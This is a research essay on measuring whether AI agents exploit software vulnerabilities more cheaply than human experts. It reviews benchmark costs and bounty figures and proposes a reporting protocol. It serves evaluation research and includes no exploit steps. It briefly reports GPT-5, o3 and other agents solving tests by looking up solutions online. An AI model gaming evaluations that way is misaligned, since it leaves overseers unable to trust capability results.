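The agent is cheaper if an expert needs longer than the break-even time. The difference, or slack, is how much uncounted human work, paid at the same wage, each exploit could need before the agent stopped being cheaper. The table applies this comparison to Fang and colleagues' three studies, using their wage of $50 an hour.

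| Study | Break-even time | Assumed human time | Slack per exploit | Slack per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 12 minutes | 100 minutes | 88 minutes | 38 minutes |
| One-day flaws | 11 minutes | 30 minutes | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Agent teams | 29 minutes | 90 minutes | 61 minutes | 11 minutes |

The last column matters if a person has to start, watch or judge every run, including the failures. In the one-day study, eight minutes of human work per run would cancel the agent's cost advantage.

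The human times are guesses and may be too high. If the expert works twice as fast and earns half as much, the website agent is still cheaper, with a break-even time of 24 minutes against 50 minutes of human work. The one-day agent becomes more expensive than the expert, at 21 minutes against 15, and so does the agent team, at 59 against 45. To be cheaper, the team would have to succeed in more than about 23% of its runs, instead of 18%. The website result is therefore the most robust of the three, but it is also the one based on sites that the researchers built to be vulnerable.

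### Set challenges

A set challenge is a self-contained hacking puzzle with a known solution and usually an automatic check of the answer. Researchers have timed experts on many of these puzzles.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts on a study of 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of 2 million tokens, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert about three hours. At Opus 4.6's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that budget costs between $10 (all input) and $50 (all output). Dividing by the 50% success rate gives $20 to $100 per success. At a wage of $50 an hour, the break-even time is 24 minutes to two hours, which is at least an hour less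 than the expert would take. Agents use mostly input tokens, so the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range.

AI agents' cost advantage over humans may shrink somewhat on longer tasks. With a budget of 2 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, it reached the same rate on tasks that take 10.5 hours. If it used its whole budget each time, it needed about one and a half times as many tokens per hour of human work replaced on the longer tasks.

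AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes a similar set of tasks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and asked experts to estimate the rest. Six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Those tokens would cost $62.50 if all were billed at the model's input price and $312.50 if all were billed at its output price. An expert paid $50 an hour would cost at least $400 per task, which is at least $87.50 more than the agent's attempt even at the output price.

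Older models had a much smaller margin. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If it used all 2.5 million tokens at Anthropic's usual Sonnet input price of $3 per million, each success would cost $9.38, leaving a margin of five minutes.

Human times for the Cybench puzzles come from hacking contests. According to *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), they are the times of the fastest group to solve each puzzle, not of a typical expert. A group may also have several people working at once. Both facts make people look cheaper than they are, so correcting for them would widen the agent's cost advantage. The break-even time is already 28 seconds, barely enough to read the puzzle, at GPT-5.5's recomputed cost of $0.39 per success.

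RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which both novices and technical users struggled with the harder challenges, even with eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots. Users with no security expertise can now solve all of them with an agent, so for these users there is no human time to compare with the agent's.

The result for the long tasks would reverse if experts were much faster than estimated. This is possible, because AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. But at the input price, Mythos Preview's break-even time is 75 minutes, so an expert would have to finish an eight-hour task in less than a sixth of the expected time. The result could also reverse if the agent needed hours of preparation that a human didn't. The challenges come ready-made, so they don't require that preparation, and nobody is defending them.

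### Flaws the agent knows about

Xint's researchers need about 15 minutes to exploit a described flaw with a coding assistant, which is the closest figure to a human time. Compared with an expert working at that speed, the 2024 one-day agent would be cheaper by only four minutes of wages.

Later agents did better. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties. They gave agents the full report on each flaw and up to three attempts to exploit it. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 27 flaws and one running GPT-4.1 exploited 22:

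$63.18 ÷ 27 = $2.34, and $5.49 ÷ 22 = $0.25

One caption in the paper labels these costs as per task, but the appendix shows that they are totals for all 40 tasks. One break-even time is three minutes and the other is 18 seconds. No expert could read a report and write an exploit in 18 seconds, so the agents' advantage in model cost holds.

The agents' advantage in total cost is less certain. Compared with an expert who takes 15 minutes per exploit, they stop being cheaper once they require 12 to 15 minutes of extra human work per exploit. If someone spent ten minutes reviewing the GPT-4.1 agent's work on each of the 40 flaws, the review would take 18 minutes per success, and the expert would be cheaper. The researchers avoided this review by writing a script to check each exploit, but they say that adding a system or task to the benchmark can take tens of hours.

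### A live network

In the ARTEMIS test, Lin and colleagues measured both AI agents and human professionals, and the professionals took 87 minutes per valid finding. At $60 an hour, the break-even time, at which a professional costs as much as the agent, was 30 to 49 minutes for the GPT-5 version and 66 to 105 for the stronger mixed-model version. The GPT-5 version cost less than the professionals, but the mixed-model version may not have, and an hour of monitoring or checking per finding could make either one cost more.

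Newer models would probably do better. A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI has put the cost of a run that long at about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's list prices are five times as high, so an attempt might cost $425 and a success about $710. At $50 an hour, the break-even time is about 14 hours, for a complete takeover instead of a single finding. But the simulated network was small and undefended, and the agent started with access to it. A real defender who noticed the first few failures could make the later attempts worthless.

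### Unknown flaws in large codebases

The OpenBSD search cost just under $20,000, which would pay for about 400 hours of work at $50 an hour. To match the agent, a person would have to find several dozen flaws in those ten 40-hour weeks, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. That would be a strong result, but nobody gave an expert the same task, so the comparison rests on a guess about how an expert would do.

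Bug counts from other projects don't settle it either. Pesoli and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla's that Mythos Preview identified 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Neither count can be set against a wage without the cost of the search and of sorting real flaws from false ones. Their own formula for defenders includes both:

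cost per validated finding = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ number of genuine flaws

Suppose each report costs $10 in tokens and takes an expert, paid $50 an hour, one hour to check. If eight in ten reports are genuine, each validated flaw costs $75, the price of an hour and a half of the expert's time. If only one in ten is genuine, each costs $600, or 12 hours. Free tokens would reduce the $600 only to $500. An agent that produces many false reports could cost more per flaw than an expert who finds one every working day, however cheap its tokens become.

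### Difficult exploits

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence of what agents can do with hard targets. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process with 21 of them, while no other model did so with the same scaffold. Mythos Preview had up to six trials per flaw, so a fair price per exploit would have to include the cost of all the trials on all 41 flaws.

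In the other test, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, with two hours per task and security defenses switched off. That is about one success per 11 hours of agent time.

Cheng and colleagues don't report how long a person would take. They do quote Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench. Lee had once discussed the approach behind one of Mythos Preview's exploits with the author of an earlier exploit for the same flaw, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. The model's exploit worked almost every time, while the public ones worked only some of the time. Timing a person on a less reliable exploit would therefore understate the cost of having a person match the model's work.

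The two Linux exploits cost under $1,000 and under $2,000. At $50 an hour, their break-even times are up to 20 and 40 hours, or perhaps twice that if failed attempts are counted. A Linux kernel specialist might beat those times on some flaws, but can earn far more than $50 an hour. At $150 an hour, the break-even times fall to about 7 and 13 hours. Either the agent or the human could be cheaper, depending on the flaw and on who would otherwise write the exploit.

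### Smart contracts: cost against takings

Studies of smart contracts compare the agent's cost with the money an exploit would bring in, which researchers can measure by running the exploit on a simulated blockchain. This avoids the problem of timing how long people take.

The two best-known studies are Anthropic's SCONE-bench project and Gervais and Zhou's *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025). Anthropic searched 2,849 contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. Gervais and Zhou built an agent called A1 and tested it with six models on 36 contracts that attackers had already stolen from.

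| | SCONE-bench search, GPT-5 | A1, all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 2,849 with no known flaw | 36 with a known flaw |
| Total model cost | $3,476 | $335.38 |
| Cost per contract scanned, one run | $1.22 | $0.78 |
| Contracts exploited | 2 | 26 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract exploited | $1,738 | $12.90 |
| Average simulated takings | $1,847 | about $359,000 |
| Average profit | $109 | not meaningful |

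A run cost about the same in both studies, but the cost per exploited contract was 135 times as high in the search, because nearly all the contracts it covered yielded no exploit. A1's takings aren't a profit, since an attacker wouldn't know in advance which 36 contracts to try. One contract also accounts for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million total.

The SCONE-bench search did some preselection too. Automatic filters cut 9.4 million contracts to 2,849, partly by dropping those with less than $1,000 available to trade. At $1.22 each, scanning all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million.

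Small changes would erase the profit of $109 per flaw. The whole search made $218, less than the cost of four and a half hours of human work at $50 an hour. It would also have lost money if someone else had exploited either flaw first. That was a real risk, since an attacker independently exploited one of them four days after the agent found it. With only two finds, the data are statistically consistent with a true cost per flaw from about $480 to $14,400.

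Gervais and Zhou estimate how much an exploit must be worth for scanning to pay. If one contract in a thousand has a suitable flaw, attackers break even when an exploit is worth $6,000, or $6 per contract scanned, while defenders need $60,000. A reward of about a tenth of the money at risk would explain the defenders' tenfold higher threshold. The SCONE-bench search found flaws at a similar rate, in about one contract in 1,400.

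Success rates vary widely between studies, so a profit estimate from one set of contracts may not carry over to another. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), five agents had up to six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. The best agent had scored 61.1% on an earlier set of curated tasks. But in an updated SCONE-bench test, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts within eight tries each, for simulated takings of $35 million.

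Successful exploits can also be worth very different amounts. On one SCONE-bench contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by exploiting the same flaw more widely, yet each counts as one exploit. But a more expensive model doesn't necessarily take much more. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), Opus 4.7 made $45.5 million in simulated profit and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 made $44.7 million.

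### What bounties measure

Zhang and colleagues used bug bounties to put a dollar value on agents' work in BountyBench. When eight agents had to find the flaws themselves, they earned a total of $9,700 in notional bounties for $1,175 in model costs. Several found the same flaws, and a company would pay for each flaw only once, so the distinct bounties come to $5,825, still about five times the model costs. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, found five of the 40 flaws for $123, while another agent using o3 cost $368 and found none.

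These figures are a reasonable guide to what a bounty hunter might earn, though they leave out the time spent writing reports and answering a company's questions, which can take weeks or months. They are a poor guide to what an attacker might gain, because a flaw with a small bounty might expose valuable data and one with a large bounty might be no use to a thief. The bounties in this set range from $10 to $30,485. Bounty programs pay for finding and fixing flaws, not for using them, so Zhang and colleagues assign no value to the exploit tasks. They acknowledge that their totals omit the harm an attack could do.

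### From cheap exploits to more break-ins

Even where agents are clearly cheaper than people, cheaper exploits need not lead to proportionally more break-ins. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers choose among several ways in, and that stolen passwords or a known flaw can cost less than a new exploit. They cite Verizon's 2025 data, in which attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, stolen or misused credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. If cheap exploits doubled the number of breaches through vulnerabilities and the rest stayed the same, total breaches would rise by 20%, but the total wouldn't rise if attackers merely switched from passwords to exploits.

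The exploit is also only part of the cost of an attack. Suppose an attack costs $500 in all, of which $25 pays an expert to write the exploit. Using the one-day agent at $8.80 instead cuts the cost of the exploit by 65% but the cost of the attack by only 3%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm follows. A cheaper exploit may increase the first two without changing the others. In the PaperCut campaign, for example, 440 break-ins led to only 12 takeovers of a whole network.

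The main reply is that cost per exploit leaves out two of an agent's advantages, scale and speed. Fang and colleagues called agents "trivially scalable" in the one-day study. If a person needed 15 minutes for each of the 2,849 contracts in the SCONE-bench search, checking them all would take 712 hours and cost about $35,600, nearly ten times what the flaws were worth. Nobody would pay for that, so the agent is doing work that would otherwise go undone rather than replacing a human worker. Zhuo and colleagues expect the same for niche and custom software.

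Scale would matter even if the agent cost as much per contract as a person. Each run was limited to one hour, so a hundred agents working at once would finish within 29 hours. An attacker would need 25 people working without a break to match that, and would have to recruit and trust them all.

Speed matters when attackers and defenders are racing to reach the same flaw. Gervais and Zhou simulated a defender using A1 against the thieves who had robbed 19 of the contracts they studied. If the defender started at once, the chance of producing an exploit before the theft was 46.5% with the best model and 13.6% with the worst. After a week's delay, it was 21.0% and 5.9%. The paper's abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range leaves out the chance that the model fails to write an exploit at all. When both ranges include that chance, a week's delay cuts the chance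 of success by a bit more than half, and no figure for cost per exploit includes that loss.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that a lower expected cost per break-in could considerably increase the number of attacks and overwhelm the analysts who investigate alerts. RAND cautions that tests that measure only attacks leave out how AI helps defenders, who can also run agents in parallel. Attackers have bottlenecks too. More agents would have shortened the PaperCut operator's delays only if the agents could have continued without the operator.

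## What would a fair protocol require?

A fair comparison would give people and agents the same targets, count what each side spends, and publish enough detail for others to redo the calculations. The ARTEMIS test came closest, but Lin and colleagues ran each version only once and left out the cost of the person monitoring it. Most of the methods needed to do better already exist in software testing and health economics.

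### Before the first run

Researchers should begin by stating whose costs they are measuring, because a company and a criminal pay for different things. Health economists call this the study's perspective. The *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 things to report when publishing the costs and benefits of a treatment. Researchers have to explain why they chose their perspective and the alternatives they compare, give the date of their prices, and disclose who funded the work. Funding matters for exploit costs too, since many published figures come from companies that sell security products or AI models.

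The researchers should then define success and decide how to check it. Crashing a program, taking control of it and stealing a database have very different costs, and anyone who defines success after seeing the results can choose the most flattering definition. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, calls for a definition of correctness and a plan made before the runs.

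Checking should include reading the logs for false successes. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found three cases of GPT-5 solving a Cybench puzzle by looking up the solution online, and one case of OpenAI's o3 doing so. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine sets of tasks, none in cybersecurity. They used a language model to search some of the logs and found agents looking up answers. They also found, after paying for one scaffold's runs, that its instructions contained real test questions.

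Logs can also show that a failure wasn't entirely the agent's fault. In three of the task sets, agents ran into an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of the tasks they failed. An attacker might hit the same obstacles or fix them, so researchers should report these failures separately instead of quietly rerunning the tasks.

Targets should come from a stated rule, such as every critical flaw disclosed in free web software during two particular months after the model's training ended. The researchers should publish how many flaws they rejected and why. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but performed like one released eight months earlier on CAISI's.

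### The same terms for both sides

People and agents need the same description of each flaw, the same source code and the same kind of machine. The human experts should also have the tools they normally use. In 2026 those tools often include an AI assistant, and the cost of its tokens should be counted as part of the human's cost.

The choice of experts can change the result severalfold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. In a separate test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers. At equal wages, an agent that cost a fifth as much as a contractor would save nothing compared with a maintainer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes the human times as those of a new hire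 or freelancer with little background. An exploit study should report how well its experts knew the software they attacked.

Those timings would need adjusting before anyone used them to estimate costs. Kwa and colleagues base a task's length on successful attempts, which is reasonable for their purpose, but only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, counting them would nearly double the human time per success. A study that includes failed attempts in the agent's costs has to include them in the human costs too.

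A fair protocol would also give human participants a reason to finish. According to the essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR gives its data on human success rates little weight because participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. Lin and colleagues' flat fee of $2,000 may have had the same weakness. Researchers could tie part of the pay to success.

A fair protocol needs to set limits in advance on how long a person may work on a target, how much the agent may spend on a run, and how many runs it gets. Without a limit on runs, a high success rate may reflect only a large number of attempts. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that retrying a model on a set of programming problems, with a little more randomness each time, did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much.

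The researchers should log every run from the first prototype onward, with its date, exact model, provider and level of access. A model's name isn't enough, because some providers have changed the model behind a name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found in 2025. Access matters because researchers sometimes test models that the public can't use. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, and disclosed this.

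Kassianik and colleagues set a good example in their record-keeping. They published the dates of their runs and counted provider errors as failures. When they reused a saved answer from a paid database, they still counted its full price as a cost, since anyone else would have to pay it.

A study should also log the human time spent on each task: choosing targets, setting them up, writing prompts, watching runs, checking results and fixing failures. Lin and colleagues counted professionals as active if they had typed something within three minutes, but some participants started a scan and came back later for the results. A study should report both active and elapsed time, because an employer may have to pay for the waiting.

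Finally, a fair protocol should list fixed and marginal costs separately. In the 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues spent money once on finding better prompts for a question-answering agent. This cut the cost of each later question by 53% with GPT-3.5, at similar accuracy. The agent became cheaper overall after 1,350 questions, so someone with only a hundred questions would have spent less without the tuning.

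### An invented study

Suppose a company with its own security testers wants to know whether an agent would exploit known web flaws for less money than they do. Researchers select 40 flaws using a published rule. The agent gets up to three runs per flaw and stops at the first success. Professionals get the same flaws and information, with a limit of two hours each. The researchers score both with an automatic test.

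The professionals exploit 30 of the 40 flaws in 44.5 hours, including time spent on failed attempts. At $60 an hour, their labor costs $2,670, and machine time brings the total to $2,700, or $90 per success. The agent exploits 24 flaws in 84 runs. Each row of the table adds one item to the agent's cost.

| Cost item added | Amount | Agent's cost per success | Professional's $90 ÷ agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
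| Successful runs only | $48 | $2.00 | 45 |
| Failed runs | $240 | $12.00 | 7.5 |
| Machines and paid tools | $24 | $13.00 | 6.9 |
| Starting, watching and reviewing runs (7 hours) | $420 | $30.50 | 3.0 |
| Development runs | $312 | $43.50 | 2.1 |
| Building the scaffold (40 hours) | $2,400 | $143.50 | 0.6 |

The same experiment could therefore support a headline that the agent is 45 times cheaper than a professional or one that it is 60% more expensive. The first four rows are marginal costs and the last two are fixed costs. The agent saves $59.50 per success before fixed costs, so it recovers its $2,712 development cost after 46 exploits. Averaged over 1,000 exploits, the full cost would be about $33 each.

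Setting up the 40 targets also took time. The researchers should report those hours but leave them out of both totals, because both sides used the targets and a real attacker would find the software already running.

The published results should also include a range for the wage:

| Hourly wage | Agent, marginal cost | Agent, fixed costs included | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $17.38 | $55.38 | $23.25 |
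| $60 | $30.50 | $143.50 | $90.00 |
| $150 | $56.75 | $319.75 | $223.50 |

The agent's marginal cost is lower than the human's at every wage, but its advantage falls from 3.9 times at $150 an hour to 1.3 times at $15.

The $30.50 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 40 flaws. Repeatedly drawing 40 flaws at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the figure each time gives a 95% interval of roughly $21 to $46. Kwa and colleagues use a more careful version of this method, resampling families of related tasks, then tasks, then runs. That would matter here if several flaws came from the same product, because an agent that can exploit one may well be able to exploit the others.

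Reporting successes at several budgets shows how many more exploits further spending produces. One run per flaw costs $132 in tokens and exploits 14 flaws. Allowing a second run brings the totals to $220 and 22 flaws, and a third brings them to $288 and 24. The last two exploits cost $34 each in tokens alone, nearly three times the average for all 24.

Researchers could draw a similar curve for people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a 2026 measure that does this for an open project to speed up the training of a small language model. METR converts the costs of model use, computing for experiments and human labor to one currency, then looks for the budget above which people give better returns than an agent.

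### Why dollars aren't enough

The invented study should also publish the token counts and dated prices behind its $288 token cost, because readers can't update the marginal cost of $30.50 per success from that figure alone. The runs used 36 million tokens of new input at $3 per million, 400 million of cached input at $0.30 and 4 million of output at $15. If all three prices later fell by two-thirds, the token cost would fall to $96 and the marginal cost per success to $22.50. If better tools also cut the human work from five minutes per run to two, the marginal cost would fall further, to $12.00.

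Prices change enough to make publishing token counts worthwhile. CAISI used a price of $1.74 per million uncached input tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, which is four times the lowest price DeepSeek has listed. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2025 that the price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. In 2024, they had recommended that researchers publish input and output token counts, and had built a simple web page for recalculating costs at current prices. Researchers now need to count cached tokens separately too.

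Researchers should publish these records with their results, because others may struggle to get them later. Ord asked METR for the costs behind its benchmark, expecting a simple answer, but METR couldn't easily provide one.

CAISI's price comparisons are a useful precedent. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI listed separate prices for new input, cached input and output, and explained its rule for choosing GPT-5.4 mini as the US model to compare. It also reported that DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across seven benchmarks. But CAISI averaged costs only over the tasks that both models solved. This compares the models on equal work but leaves out the money spent on failures, so the averages aren't costs per success.

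Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. In CAISI's first comparison, GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025).

### The cost and risk of full accounting

Timing people is expensive. At $60 an hour, the 2,529 hours in Kwa and colleagues' study would cost about $152,000 in wages, while the 21,730 agent runs in the 2025 leaderboard study cost about $40,000. The expense is also growing as agents improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* states that models had nearly saturated even an expanded set of tasks, so the next set needs longer tasks, which take more human hours to time.

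Timing human experts is expensive, which is a good reason to time them on only a sample of targets or to share one set of timings among many studies. Human timings stay useful longer than agent results, though they need updating as experts adopt better tools. Expense is a weaker reason to publish a ratio based on a guessed human time, because researchers who can't afford to time anyone can instead publish the agent's cost and the break-even time, and let readers judge whether an expert would be faster.

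Existing human results often can't be used to estimate labor costs, because an accuracy score can't be converted into a cost without a time. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human result, but only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

Nobody can observe what criminals pay, which is a second objection to the protocol. But researchers can measure hours and tokens and apply a range of prices to them. In the invented study, the agent's marginal cost is lower across the whole price range, while including the fixed costs of a small campaign makes the professional cheaper across that same range. Neither result depends on knowing the true wage. Where a result does depend on the wage, researchers should report the wage at which it changes. The objection is much stronger against using these figures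 to predict how many attacks will happen.

The most serious objection is that detailed cost data could show attackers which model and scaffold to use, or which software is easiest to break into. Kassianik and colleagues published only methods and aggregate figures, without exploit instructions, and that is enough for nearly everything in the protocol, since total tokens, success counts and minutes of review reveal little about how an exploit works. Full logs reveal far more, so although Kapoor and colleagues released all of theirs in 2025, about 2.5 billion tokens, an exploit study should show its logs only to trusted reviewers. It should also withhold results for named products until the flaws have been fixed.

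Lin and colleagues went further and released ARTEMIS itself. They argue that this adds little risk because similar tools exist and are easy to build, that defenders need affordable tools, and that regulators need evidence. These arguments are more convincing as reasons to publish cost tables than as reasons to release a working agent. A ranking of scaffolds by cost per exploit would still save an attacker some experiments, so researchers could reasonably withhold it. But attackers can learn their own costs from a few runs and the bill, while defenders and governments mostly depend on published figures.

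### A version for small studies

A small team can publish a usable figure without running the human trial. It needs to state whose cost it is measuring, how it chose and checked the targets, and what all the runs cost, including the failures. It should also report the number of runs, successes and distinct targets, the number of tokens of each type, the date of the prices used, and at least a rough estimate of human time, broken down by task.

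*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, has a sensible rule that developers who don't run a human trial should explain why a human comparison wasn't appropriate or feasible and supply another reference point. For human time, Erol and colleagues suggest using, in order of preference, times recorded during task creation, times from closely related work, or an inference from the setting, such as the rules of a contest.

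A team with little money may also want to test fewer targets. *DeltaSelect* (2026) describes how to pick a fixed set of tasks that fits a budget and still shows whether a change to an agent made a difference. Tasks chosen for this purpose may be harder or easier than the rest, which could skew an estimate of cost per exploit, so a random sample of the targets is safer for that estimate.

A checklist alone won't ensure good reporting. Husereau and colleagues cite a study of 50 articles that referred to the earlier version of their standard, and only 42% of those articles used it appropriately. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three AI developers' reports with STREAM and finds that they include many of the recommended details inconsistently. Husereau and colleagues advise against turning their list into a score, but they ask authors to write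 "Not reported" beside anything missing, which takes little effort and shows readers where the gaps are. The table applies the minimum version to the April 2024 one-day study.

| Item | One-day study |
|---|---|
| Whose cost | An attacker who has the flaw's description |
| Verifier | The researchers, by hand |
| Runs, successes, distinct flaws | 75, 30, 13 |
| Model cost, failures included | $264 |
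| Tokens | About 26 million in, 128,000 out |
| Prices per million tokens | $10 in, $30 out (OpenAI list price, April 2024) |
| Cost per success | $8.80 |
| Break-even time | 11 minutes at $50 an hour |
| Flaws rejected | Not reported |
| Development runs | Not reported |
| Human minutes by task | Not reported |

Anyone can still reprice the tokens in this table, but only Fang and colleagues could fill in the last three rows.
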